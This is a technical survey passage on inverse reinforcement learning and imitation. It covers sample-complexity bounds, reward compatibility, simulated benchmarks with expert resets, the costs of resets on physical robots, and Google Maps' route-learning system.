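For small ε, RLP needs at most on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the states and actions of the policy used to judge the reward. If the episodes are recorded from the expert and the reward is judged on the expert's own states, C is 1, and H⁴ falls to H³ when rewards are at most 1. Recordings with good coverage thus remove the need to choose queries freely, but the bound guarantees little about states that the recordings miss.

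The online version, RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration), collects its own data. It begins with *reward-free exploration*, in which the learner explores without any reward so that the data will be useful for whichever reward it considers later. This produces a mixture of policies that covers the environment well. The learner then runs this mixture while collecting expert labels, and gives a subset of the data to RLP. RLE uses at most on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, where the number of actions, A, replaces C.

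That theorem holds only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For the coarse peg task, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, and the formula then gives more than 10⁶⁰ episodes. The result shows that polynomial learning is possible with start-state access, but not that it is practical. RLE also needs an expert label at every step of the data it collects.

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for the online setting is of order H³SA × min(S, A)/ε². It is close to the upper bound if there are at least as many actions as states, which is rare. In the coarse peg task, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

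### One unusual answer in a million states

All these bounds grow with the number of states S, which is enormous when the states are camera images. Ordinary reinforcement learning often avoids this growth by assuming more structure. In a *linear MDP*, d known features describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Known algorithms can then find a good policy in a number of episodes that depends on d instead of S.

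Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that this structure isn't enough to recover the feasible set. In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), they give a short proof that some linear MDPs require at least S expert queries. Their example, adapted to the peg arm, is a one-step task in which the arm can move slowly or quickly. Every candidate reward gives θ points for a slow move and 0 for a quick one, with the same θ in every state.

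If the expert always moves slowly, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it moves quickly in even one state, slow moves can't be better there, and they can't be worse elsewhere, so only θ = 0 is feasible. With a million states, a learner that has seen the expert move slowly in 999,999 of them still doesn't know whether θ must be 0.

The theorem concerns only the number of expert queries. The example lasts a single step, so the learner has no transitions to learn. If the learner already knows the expert's policy in every state, about H⁵d²/ε² episodes are enough in a linear MDP, regardless of the number of states. Requiring similar states to have similar features doesn't remove the problem, because the expert may still act differently in them.

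### Reward compatibility

The definition of the feasible set causes much of this difficulty, since one quick move in a million states rules out every reward except zero. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score. The *non-compatibility* of a reward r is

J(best policy, r) − J(expert, r)

or how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under r. The feasible rewards are those with a score of zero. If the expert moves quickly in one of a million equally likely states, the reward with θ = 1 has a score of one millionth. The learner can accept it by allowing a small tolerance.

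Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, tests one proposed reward at a time. It begins with reward-free exploration, then does the following for each reward:

1. Average the reward's total over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's score.
2. Use the exploration data to estimate the best possible score.
3. Accept the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

CATY-IRL needs only ordinary demonstrations, with no expert queries. For a finite list of |R| rewards, it needs on the order of H² log(|R|/δ)/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. With 1,000 rewards, H = 20, δ = 0.01 and an allowed error ε of 2 points in total reward, that is about 1,200 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

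Exploration requires more interaction. In a linear MDP with 10 features, the bound of order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² gives about 120 million episodes for the same accuracy, which would take the peg robot nearly four years at one second per episode. Without linear structure, the bound for testing arbitrary rewards is of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε². In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

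Even unlimited demonstrations can't replace this exploration. Suppose the technician always approaches the hole slowly, and a quick approach would either seat the peg sooner or make no difference. Under a reward for early seating, the technician is optimal only in the second case, but no recording shows what a quick approach does. For learners that can't explore, Lazzati and colleagues propose calculating the best and worst scores consistent with the data.

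### From a reward back to a policy

A reward with a good compatibility score can still lead to a terrible policy. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup. The true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so the expert eats the muffin. A candidate reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup has a non-compatibility of only 0.01, because the muffin is nearly the best choice under it. But a learner trained on this candidate eats the soup and loses 2 points under the true reward, the largest loss possible.

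Lowering the threshold to zero doesn't solve this, because the zero reward is feasible and gives the learner no reason to prefer the muffin. Zhao and colleagues' planning guarantee avoids the problem only if the learner knows which V and penalties correspond to the true reward, and it can't determine them from demonstrations. Even with the right reward, the learner has to find a good policy, which can again require resets or exploration.

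An imitator doesn't have to choose among the candidate rewards because it matches the expert under all of them, so the lower bounds for recovering rewards don't apply to it. In the million-state example, a learner that always moves slowly disagrees with the expert in at most one state, and a few demonstrations would be enough to suggest that policy. Recovering the feasible set there takes a million expert queries.

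Reward-free exploration can still help an imitator. Once the learner has a model that predicts the value of every policy under every candidate reward, it can solve the whole imitation problem in the model, with no new environment interactions when the reward changes. MB-TAIL works this way, so it explores only once.

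## Experiments in simulation

A worst-case theorem gives little idea of how much an algorithm helps on an ordinary control task, so the papers that prove the guarantees also include experiments in simulators. Three of the four studies below use two kinds of task. In *locomotion*, a simulated body with one or more legs has to move forward, in episodes of up to 1,000 time steps. In *antmaze*, a four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze to a goal.

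| Algorithm | Tasks | Expert data | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER (2023) | Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, two large ant mazes | 25 demonstrations, a public dataset for the mazes | 10 |
| HyPE and HyPER (2024) | Ant, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker, two large ant mazes | 64 demonstrations, a public dataset for the mazes | 5 or 10 |
| GUITAR (2025), main tests | Small ant mazes with a block or a time limit, Ant and Humanoid with altered bodies | 100,000 state-action pairs | 5 or 10 |
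| OVI (2026) | CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander, Pendulum | 10 rounds of expert queries | 50 |

### Expert resets on walking robots

Swamy and colleagues trained an expert for each robot with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave every learner 25 of its demonstrations, enough to rule out a shortage of data. The learners used the same kind of network as the expert, so they could represent its policy (the realisable setting).

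Under these conditions behavioural cloning already matches the expert, so Swamy and colleagues made the locomotion tasks harder to leave the other methods room for improvement. At each time step, with a fixed probability, the simulator replaced the policy's chosen action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no such disturbances, so cloning had to handle them without having seen them in training, while FILTER and standard IRL encountered them throughout training. Outperforming cloning in this set-up is therefore evidence about handling disturbances absent from the demonstrations, but little evidence about whether cloning can learn to walk.

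The more informative comparison is with MM, a standard IRL algorithm that trains under the same disturbances but always begins from the ordinary start. MM is a strong baseline, a version of GAIL with a different measure of the gap between expert and learner, a more efficient policy optimiser and two changes that stabilise training. When Ren and colleagues later ran both on Humanoid for a million steps, GAIL improved slowly and stayed far below MM. If Swamy and colleagues had compared FILTER with off-the-shelf GAIL, gains from better engineering would have looked like gains from resets.

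FILTER, which begins some or all of its rollouts in expert states, found strong policies significantly faster than MM on four of the five tasks, counting the two mazes. Two versions of FILTER that choose the reward differently performed about equally well.

The best share of rollouts to start in expert states (α) depended on the task. On the walking robots, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the mixture helps a robot learn to get up to speed before it has to match the expert's gait. In the mazes, α = 1 worked better, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the way. Lowering α gradually during training did no better than keeping it at 0.5. They advise setting α higher where exploration is harder. But they chose these values by comparing results, which would be harder for a user who has demonstrations but no reward function.

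Their plots also leave out some of the interaction, because the horizontal axis counts only the steps used to improve the policy. After every 5,000 of these steps, the algorithm runs four complete episodes to update the reward, which can add another 4,000. One million plotted steps may therefore represent up to 1.8 million actual steps. Swamy and colleagues ran MM in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but an estimate of the interaction needed on a real robot would have to include the missing episodes.

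### Adding the expert's actions to the policy search

HyPE uses demonstrations in the policy search, and HyPER resets inside a learned model. Ren and colleagues tested both on four robots, with 64 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and, again, random disturbances. HyPE and the other interactive methods without a learned model ran for a million environment steps. HyPER ran for 150,000, and the plots extend its last score as a flat line. At the peg robot's rate of twenty commands a second, a million steps would take about 14 hours of motion and 150,000 about two.

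HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance much sooner than MM, FILTER and the other baselines, and their lead grew on the harder robots. Ren and colleagues think the two algorithms beat FILTER because they use the expert's actions as well as its states. Another baseline, IQ-Learn, learns a value function directly, without a separate reward function. It performed worse than behavioral cloning on some robots and was unstable on others.

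HyPER needs fewer environment steps than HyPE but more computation. According to the settings in the paper's appendix, HyPER makes 30 policy updates per environment step on Ant and Hopper, or 4.5 million in total, while HyPE makes one per step, or a million in total. HyPER also has to train seven dynamics networks. The extra computation is reasonable on a physical robot, but in a fast simulator it may well take longer than running the additional environment steps.

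HyPER is also more sensitive than HyPE to a shortage of demonstrations. With five demonstrations instead of 64, HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods, but HyPER did rather poorly. Ren and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to fit an accurate model to so little data. They suggest adding recordings that are easier to obtain, such as weaker demonstrations or undirected robot play.

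Having few demonstrations is one of the better reasons to interact with the environment. The main locomotion tests used 25 or 64 demonstrations and no disturbances. Behavioral cloning would have been enough under those conditions, so a practitioner would have little need for IRL.

### FILTER's two scores on antmaze

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues reported that FILTER achieved the best known scores on the large ant mazes among methods that never see rewards. In 2024, Ren and colleagues, including all four researchers from the 2023 paper, reported that FILTER scored zero on the same mazes.

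A footnote explains the conflict. The best earlier runs had also used hybrid training, with demonstrations in the policy search. According to the footnote, the 2023 paper doesn't explicitly mention this, but that paper's appendix describes the procedure. On the mazes, FILTER and MM stored demonstrations and the learner's rollouts separately and drew each training batch from one or the other with equal probability. When a batch came from the demonstrations, an extra term pulled the policy towards the recorded actions. The algorithm that did so well in 2023 was therefore FILTER combined with hybrid training, the main component of HyPE.

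The 2024 results make it possible to separate the two ingredients:

| | Ordinary starts | Expert resets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search without demonstrations | MM: zero | FILTER: zero |
| Policy search with demonstrations | HyPE: above zero, below cloning | HyPE with resets: above cloning |

Resets alone achieved nothing in these runs, but they helped considerably once the policy search also learned from the demonstrations. The 2023 maze scores are therefore not evidence for resets alone. These results are compatible with the polynomial guarantees, which allow far more interaction than these runs had and assume policy updates that a neural network can only approximate.

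The two papers also differ in their settings. On the mazes, the reward network's initial learning rate was ten times higher in the 2024 paper than in the 2023 paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because HyPE with resets succeeded at the higher rate.

In 2025, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapted the 2024 code and ran FILTER on the large mazes again, and this time resets to the full dataset appear to have worked. They describe using resets and some initial training by cloning, but do not mention demonstrations in the policy search. It is therefore less clear what FILTER needs on these mazes than the 2024 footnote suggests.

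The 2025 runs also compared different parts of the dataset as reset states. Resetting only to states from episodes shorter than 500 steps worked about as well as resetting to states from all episodes, whereas resetting only to states from the longer episodes failed. The short episodes cover less of the maze and concentrate on areas nearer the goals. In the theory, a reset distribution should cover every state that a good policy visits. In this maze only some of those states were needed, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open how to identify them in advance.

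HyPER beat cloning on the mazes without any resets in the real environment. It needed about a tenth as much interaction as HyPE with resets to match cloning's score. Part of this reduction came from the demonstrations, because Ren and colleagues first trained the dynamics model on 80,000 recorded steps. With only 10,000 or 25,000 steps, some regions of the maze had almost no data. Inside the model, HyPER first reset to expert states near the end of an episode and then moved gradually back to the start, as PSDP does.

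Behavioural cloning needs no environment interaction, so the benefit of interaction on these mazes is only the improvement over cloning's score. Cloning also performed better here than in most earlier work, because Swamy and colleagues had added the goal's location to the policy's observations and Ren and colleagues kept this change.

### Reset states that the learner can reach

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues designed their main experiments so that the learner could not copy the expert. In the first, the expert reaches the goal of a small maze through the top corridor and earns a reward of 1. A block closes that corridor for the learner, which has to use the bottom one and can earn at most 0.9. GUITAR reset the learner to states from the bottom route, FILTER reset it to the expert's states, and MM used ordinary starts. Of these three methods, only GUITAR solved the maze.

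The reset states, however, helped GUITAR a great deal. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues got them by training another policy with reinforcement learning in the learner's own maze and recording 100,000 of its state-action pairs. They treat this policy as the best one the learner could play. In practice nobody would know that policy, and an engineer who had it could simply use it. Neither of the two cloning baselines learned from these recordings alone, although that would be the obvious comparison. They used either the expert's data or both datasets combined.

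The experiment also helped the reward step by limiting its input to the ant's horizontal position, because a reward based on the full position could have penalised the learner for taking the bottom corridor. This choice is reasonable, but it depends on a person knowing which differences from the expert are harmless.

A second maze experiment avoids most of these problems. The learner had the same maze as the expert but only 50 time steps, too few to reach the second half. GUITAR took its reset states from the expert, leaving out those past the point where the learner's time would run out. The only difference between the algorithms was that FILTER also reset the learner to states it could never reach. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, though by less than in the blocked maze. This is the paper's clearest evidence that resets to unreachable states waste interactions. An engineer who knows the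 time limit could apply the same cutoff.

In a third set of experiments, the learner's body differed from the expert's. For example, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues shifted the range of two of Humanoid's hip joints by 25 degrees, raised the size parameter of its right thigh by 50%, and enlarged Ant's leg segments by 38%. FILTER can't run in this setting because the new body can't take the expert's recorded poses. The learner learned faster when reset to states from a policy trained with the new body than when it began from ordinary starts. Cloning performed poorly, as it did in the mazes.

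An appendix reports experiments with worse data and a simulator that need not load arbitrary states. The learner gets less than one full episode of expert data: 50 state-action pairs for Ant, 100 for Humanoid and 600 for Hopper. The additional data come from the expert's policy, with random actions taken 25% of the time for Ant and 5% for Humanoid and Hopper. To imitate a reset, a cloned policy controls the robot from the usual start for a random number of steps before the learner takes over.

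The substitute resets helped more when this cloned policy performed better. On Humanoid, where cloning did badly, they gave no visible benefit. The method needs access only to start states, so a physical robot could use it, but running the cloned policy in each rollout would take real time. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and a handover at a uniformly random step, the cloned policy runs for about 500 steps on average.

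In this appendix the learner has the same body as the expert, so the tests do not combine mediocre reset data with a learner that can't copy the expert. The main practical argument for GUITAR was about that combination, which the experiments leave largely untested.

### Learners with smaller networks than the expert

Viano and colleagues studied a different kind of misspecification, where the learner's network is too small to copy the expert's policy. They used four small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. The expert's network had two layers of 64 neurons. The learner's also had two layers, but their width ranged from 2 to 64 neurons.

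In each of ten rounds, OVI and DAgger ran one episode with the learner, and the expert labelled every state it visited. Behavioural cloning and SPOIL, a method that learns values from recordings alone, got ten expert episodes. With 64 neurons per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the network shrank. OVI had the best average score at every width and performed well even with two neurons per layer.

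The averages hide differences between tasks. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two methods that learn values, OVI and SPOIL, clearly beat the two that copy actions. In Pendulum and LunarLander, the two methods that query the expert did best. OVI both learns values and queries the expert, which may be why it did well throughout. Viano and colleagues leave open why the results differ between tasks.

The scores are scaled so that 1 is the expert's return and 0 is the return of a very bad policy. In LunarLander these returns are 270 and −600, so a policy with a return of zero scores 0.69. A high average score can therefore include landings well below the expert's standard.

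The number of environment interactions is far smaller than in the IRL experiments. Ten CartPole episodes of at most 500 steps take up to 5,000 environment steps, compared with a million for HyPE. But they also require up to 5,000 answers from the expert, while HyPE requires none. Answering 5,000 queries at one per second would take the expert about an hour and a half.

The tested version of OVI differs from the one in the theorem. It learns a single policy for the whole episode instead of one per time step, and it trains on expert states as well as the learner's own because this improved results. The tests support the general idea of learning values from expert queries more than the theorem's numbers.

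Viano and colleagues also built an artificial task in which many different policies are optimal. OVI closed the gap to the expert's return much faster than DAgger, even though its behaviour never became more like the expert's. DAgger's behaviour did, but DAgger needed more data because it was also learning choices that don't affect the return. This result is direct evidence about the mechanism in the theory, which is harder to isolate in a standard benchmark.

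### Speed at a single horizon

None of these four studies measures how the number of interactions grows with the horizon. That would require running the same task at, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps and recording how many interactions each algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. If FILTER needs half as many steps as MM at a horizon of 1,000, the saving could be a factor of two at every horizon, or it could grow exponentially with the horizon. The 50-step limit in the GUITAR experiment doesn't settle this, because it also changes what the learner can achieve.

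The locomotion results show that the tree with one rewarded leaf is a poor model of these tasks. Even with only two actions per step, a 1,000-step episode has about 10³⁰¹ possible action sequences, yet MM makes substantial progress on Humanoid within a million steps. This is probably because the learned reward can favour partial progress, as a robot that takes three steps before falling looks more like the expert than one that falls at once. The large mazes are closer to the tree, since MM scored zero on them in 2024. But a slow polynomial algorithm would also score zero after a fixed budget of interactions.

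The three studies of resets and hybrid training are not independent, because Swamy and Choudhury co-wrote all three and the GUITAR experiments use a modified copy of the HyPE code. Comparisons with FILTER as a baseline in the later papers are useful checks by people who know the algorithm well, but they can carry over the same design choices.

Most of the robots in these tests also only have to move their own bodies, whereas the peg task requires predicting what happens when the arm touches something else. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) uses manipulation tasks partly for this reason, since planning-based IRL had worked well in navigation but it was unclear whether the benefits would extend to interactions with objects. In its simulated task, a Franka robot arm pushes a four-centimetre block, with 27 demonstrations and five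 runs. The block starts within a ten-by-six-centimetre area, so even this task covers a narrow range of starting positions.

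## Evidence from physical robots and deployed systems

An expert reset on a physical robot requires moving the robot and the objects around it into a recorded state, which is impossible for many useful states. Researchers have instead placed objects by hand, scripted the resets, trained robots to undo their own work, or trained in a simulator first. Each substitute introduces its own errors. Most of these studies use ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation, so they provide more evidence about the practical difficulty of resets than about IRL itself.

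### Why an expert state is hard to recreate

Suppose a demonstration of the peg task includes a moment when the peg is 4 mm into the hole, tilted by two degrees and sliding down at 3 cm a second. A technician could clamp the peg at that depth and angle, but it would be standing still. To restore the speed, the arm has to start further back and accelerate, so it performs part of the task that the reset was meant to skip. The force between the peg and the rim is even harder to restore, because a tiny shift in position can change it a great deal. If the arm has no force sensor, the recording doesn't show what the force was.

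A running humanoid is even harder to reset. At some moments both feet are off the ground, and the state includes the speed and rotation of the whole body. To reset the robot to one of these moments, someone would have to throw it forward at running speed with its legs swinging at the right rate. Hanging it from a frame in the right pose restores the joint angles but not the momentum. Many attempts would also end in a fall, which can damage the robot or hurt someone nearby. Ren and colleagues give danger and lost time as reasons to reduce real-world interaction.

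Demonstrations from a person or another robot may also contain poses that the learner's body can't take. Even recordings made on the learner's own arm can be impossible to copy exactly. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Improving Robots* that a neural network needs time to process each camera image, which delays its commands, so the best action for the network can differ from the one the expert took by remote control.

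A robot can also get into states it cannot leave, for example by pushing an object out of its own reach. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason a learner may need to ask a person for help.

### What one attempt costs

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured these costs on a small home-built arm. One policy moved a cube from the table to a tray and another moved it back, so each task reset the other. The policies did not learn during the measurements.

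Under the simplest scheduling rule, the arm made 47 attempts in 31 minutes and succeeded 37 times. It averaged 50 seconds of robot time and 7,690 degrees of joint movement per success, or about 21 full turns summed across all joints. Failed attempts took 20% of the robot's time, and returning the arm to its home pose and checking where the cube was took another 26%. A person had to step in five times, counting the set-up at the start of sessions. In 2021, Sharma and colleagues suggested that one intervention every few hours or days might be reasonable to arrange.

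A second rule, which triggered a request for help after two failures in a row, raised human time from 2.3 to 10.4 seconds per success. Most of that came from cubes knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. The comparison between the rules is weak because there were only five sessions in total, but it shows how much human time a single unrecoverable state can take.

The return to the home pose was essential. In an early version of the system without it, the policy for filling the tray failed in all five attempts. Each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every demonstration had begun from the home pose.

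Resets take longer when a person has to place the objects every time. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 200-episode session in which a robot routed a rope through clips. The session lasted about 5.2 hours, including 104 minutes of robot motion. An average episode took 94 seconds, and the robot moved for 31 of them. At that ratio, the 14 hours of motion in HyPE's million simulated steps would require an operator for about 42 hours.

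### Starting from almost the same place

Reinforcement learning on real robot arms can still be quick if the starting states vary little. Ankile and colleagues collected figures for four earlier systems (SERL, HiL-SERL, ConRFT and RL-100) and for their own method, Mulligan. The table gives one task for each.

| System and task | What varies at the start | Demonstrations | Practice | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
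| SERL, circuit-board insertion | Arm, within 10 × 10 cm | 20 | Not stated | 20 minutes |
| HiL-SERL, cable clipping | Object, within 4 cm and 10° | 20 | 28,000 steps | 1.25 hours |
| ConRFT, wheel insertion | Object, within 2 cm | 30 | 80–120 episodes | 1 hour |
| RL-100, orange juicing | Object, on a 29 × 20 cm tray | 109 | 1,781 episodes | 31.5 hours |
| Mulligan, marker insertion | Pen, within 15 × 30 cm at any angle, and its holder | 100 | About 82,000 steps, including demonstrations | 91 minutes of motion, plus 367 of evaluation |

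The last column is only a rough guide because the papers define robot time differently. The Mulligan figure, for example, leaves out all the time spent placing objects. HiL-SERL, ConRFT and Mulligan also have an operator who takes over when the policy goes wrong, so their savings in interactions are partly offset by the expert's time.

Narrowing the range of starting states avoids the need for expert resets by making the problem easier, but the resulting policy may fail outside that range. Ankile and colleagues tested this in simulation with an arm placing a square nut on a peg. RLPD, the learning algorithm inside HiL-SERL, succeeded 84% of the time when the nut's starting position varied little and the peg stayed fixed, but never when both varied widely. HiL-SERL, which adds human interventions, succeeded 94% of the time on the narrow version and 2% on the broad one.

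Mulligan keeps the wide range of starting positions but chooses them more carefully. After each round of training, the operator places the objects where the policy has just failed, then uses the remaining episodes for positions far from any tried before. This makes sense when failures cluster, as they did for one policy, where 95% of the failures came from 25% of the starting positions.

On three real tasks, the full method scored 10 to 34 percentage points higher than a standard interactive method with evenly spread starts. Besides choosing its starts, it used a learned value function to choose between actions, so the final real-robot results don't isolate the effect of the starts. In a simulated test that kept the learner the same, choosing the starts helped.

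These resets are still much weaker than the ones in the theory. The operator chooses where the pen and its holder lie before the task begins, but doesn't start the robot with the pen halfway into the holder.

Scripts can partly replace arbitrary resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), scripted manipulation skills bring a real robot directly to the start of the hardest phase, such as inserting a pin or seating a graphics card. PSDP similarly begins near the end of the task. The script must already be able to perform the earlier phases. If it always presents the pin neatly and the learned policy later presents it at an angle, the learner has practised the insertion from the wrong states.

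Resetting only the arm is easier than resetting the whole scene because a motion planner can do it without a person. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning with infrequent resets, tests this on a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Arm resets raised the model's success rate by 25 percentage points at one interval between full scene resets, and by 10 points at an interval eight times as long. They correct the drift in the arm's position but leave the objects wherever they ended up.

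### Policies that undo the task

A robot can also learn to reset itself. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies in simulation, one to do the task and one to return to the start. The reset policy's value function estimated the chance of getting back. The algorithm checked this estimate before each action of the task policy and switched to the reset policy early if the estimate was too low. A manual reset followed only after the reset policy had failed a set number of times.

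On a pushing task, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. For a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward. However, it introduces a new source of error because it can misjudge which states are recoverable. If the value function is too optimistic about an unfamiliar state, the cheetah goes over the cliff, and if it is too pessimistic, the robot never explores far enough to learn the task.

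Even a perfect reset policy of this kind provides only start-state access. It saves human effort, but the learner still has to find the reward from the start state, so the exponential lower bounds for search still apply.

Sharma and colleagues found in 2021 that a simulated peg task was still very difficult to learn without frequent resets. With normal resets, the learner reached the maximum score of 1.00. Three methods designed to work with few resets scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02, although two of them did well at closing a door. The peg tended to get stuck around the goal box, and without resets the learner spent much of its time in states from which it learned little.

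Running depends less on resets, provided the robot stays upright. In the same study, once the researchers fixed an instability in how a simulated cheetah learned values, it could go a very long time without a reset and keep improving its gait while it ran. A simulated fish swimming to a target did much worse, because it had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again.

On a task of moving a mug around a table, policies trained with few resets also coped better with unfamiliar starting states. When Sharma and colleagues tested the finished policies from such states, the score of the policy trained with normal resets fell by 37%, while the scores of two policies trained with few resets fell by 2% and 14%. Training had exposed those two policies to a wider range of states.

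MEDAL, an algorithm introduced in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), comes closer to expert resets. Its backward policy aims for the states throughout the demonstrations instead of only the ordinary start. In *Self-Improving Robots*, the 2023 team extended it to camera images and a real Franka arm. The extended algorithm, MEDAL++, works as follows:

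1. The expert records a few demonstrations of doing the task and a few of undoing it.
2. The forward policy tries the task for a fixed number of steps. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to tell the last states of the demonstrations from the states the robot reaches.
3. The backward policy takes over for a fixed number of steps. A second classifier rewards it for reaching states that look like the earlier parts of the demonstrations.
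4. The forward policy starts again from wherever the backward policy stopped.

The forward reward resembles the reward step in IRL because the classifier keeps learning to distinguish the robot from the expert. The classifier compares only states, so it doesn't penalise the network for actions that differ because of the network's delay. The policy search also uses the expert's actions, as HyPE does.

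The team tested MEDAL++ on four tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg. Autonomous practice raised the success rate by 30 to 70% over behavioural cloning. This is encouraging for the general idea, but a comparison with cloning can't show how much of the gain came from starting near expert states rather than from practice, the learned reward or the use of demonstrations in the policy search.

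MEDAL++ uses a backward policy that tries to reach expert states, instead of loading them directly. Early in training, this policy is bad at reaching them. Later, it may reach the easy expert states but miss the difficult ones, such as a peg just entering the hole, so the forward policy gets little practice where it needs it most. The guarantee for PSDP tolerates very little mismatch between the states the robot starts from and the expert's states. If the backward policy runs for as many steps as the forward policy, it also takes up half of the robot's interaction.

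Other robots have trained for long periods without human resets by practising tasks that undo one another. Telrandhe and Sharma cite a 2021 study by Gupta and colleagues in which a robotic hand trained this way for over 60 hours. According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a system called Robot-Trains-Robot instead uses a second robot as a teacher, which resets a real humanoid, keeps it safe and provides its rewards. The teacher can pick up a fallen humanoid, but it would struggle, as a person would, to put one into the middle of a running stride.

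### Resetting in simulation and transferring the policy

Researchers can train a humanoid robot to follow a recorded movement by starting simulated episodes at random moments in the recording. The robot can then practise landing a jump before it has learned to take off. The simulator can set the robot's pose and velocities mid-movement, as long as the recording contains the velocities or allows them to be estimated. On the real robot, the trained policy starts from an ordinary standing pose and needs no resets.

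If the recording shows a person, someone must first adapt it to the robot's body. If the robot's legs are shorter, copying the person's joint angles may leave its feet above the floor, and an episode that starts in that pose begins with a fall that isn't in the recording.

The larger risk is that the simulator's physics differ from reality. In the peg task, the simulated rim might be slightly more slippery than the real one. A policy that learned the insertion first would push too gently, and the policies for earlier steps would have learned to rely on that push. More simulated practice doesn't correct this, because it uses the same slippery rim.

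*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces OmniReset, a method for robot manipulation that generates varied simulated starting states in which the robot and objects are already interacting. The learner needs no demonstrations and little reward design. The researchers then trained camera-based policies to copy the policies learned in simulation and ran them on a real robot without further training. The camera-based policies retried after failures and completed complex tasks that involve contact, though the abstract describes their success rates only as "non-trivial". The result supports using broad resets in a simulator, but the study didn't test expert resets.

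A learned model is an alternative when no good simulator exists. HyPER resets inside such a model, and *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, the 2026 paper with the block-pushing task, also relies on one. A learned model introduces its own errors, which are likely to be largest in places the robot has not visited.

### What these robot studies leave untested

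None of the robot studies described here measures how the number of interactions grows as a task gets longer, which is the subject of the proofs by Swamy and colleagues. None of the studies reports a comparison between expert resets and ordinary starts that keeps the reward learning, demonstrations and policy search the same. The experiments with FILTER, HyPE and GUITAR made such comparisons, but only in simulation.

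The theory of misspecification also lacks a hardware test. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues predict that a robot with a different body from the expert's should learn faster when reset to states it can reach itself. Testing this would require resetting one robot both to those states and to the expert's, which might be physically impossible for it.

A first test of the horizon prediction looks practical, at least for a task where a script can place the robot in the later phases. The test could compare two kinds of start at four task lengths, with five runs for each combination. If every run took the 1.25 hours that HiL-SERL needed for cable clipping, the 40 runs would take 50 hours of robot time. The longer tasks would probably need more time per run, and some runs from the ordinary start might never succeed.

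### Planning routes in Google Maps

Google Maps' IRL system learns which routes people prefer from the trips they take, not by trial and error, so it avoids the problem of resets. In the Markov decision process, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn onto another segment. Each turn has a known outcome, so the algorithm can calculate where a route leads without anyone driving it.

The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, as in the tree with one rewarded leaf. But roads rejoin, so many routes share segments. A graph search only needs to store the best route from each segment to the destination, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the map, not the number of routes.

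The map is still enormous. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a worldwide network of about 200 million states and a training set of 110 million routes. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. For every recorded trip, their algorithm, RHIP, does the following:

1. Find the best route to the trip's destination from every segment under the current reward.
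2. Near the route the traveller took, consider all the alternatives and give the better ones higher probability.
3. Beyond a fixed number of steps, assume that the traveller follows the single best route.
4. Change the reward to favour the segments the traveller used over those the algorithm predicted.

Considering all the alternative routes is slow, while following only the best one is fast but less realistic. Considering alternatives for the first ten steps and then following the best route gave the most accurate routes. It also trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL, which considers alternatives all the way to the destination.

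Learning a reward is also convenient because the same reward for a narrow lane or a steep hill applies wherever the traveller is going. A policy stored as a table would need separate entries for each destination, or about 200 million times as many. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that Google calculates and stores the rewards for all segments in advance. When someone asks for directions, a fast graph search finds the route with the highest total reward.

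The final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years of computation on a large cluster. It raised the share of trips that exactly matched the suggested route from about 43% to about 50%, a relative increase of 15.9% over Google's hand-tuned baseline. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the increase was 24.1%. Barnes describes both as global results, but according to the paper, two-wheeler data was not available globally and those figures are for a group of test cities.

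Most of the gain came from using IRL with a very detailed reward model of 360 million parameters. RHIP itself improved accuracy over the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

An exact match is also an imperfect measure of what people prefer, because the trips came from people using the app's navigation, some of whom were presumably following its suggestions. That would tend to favor the existing system in the comparison, so it doesn't explain the improvement. Barnes also mentions benefits in live experiments with users, but gives no figures.

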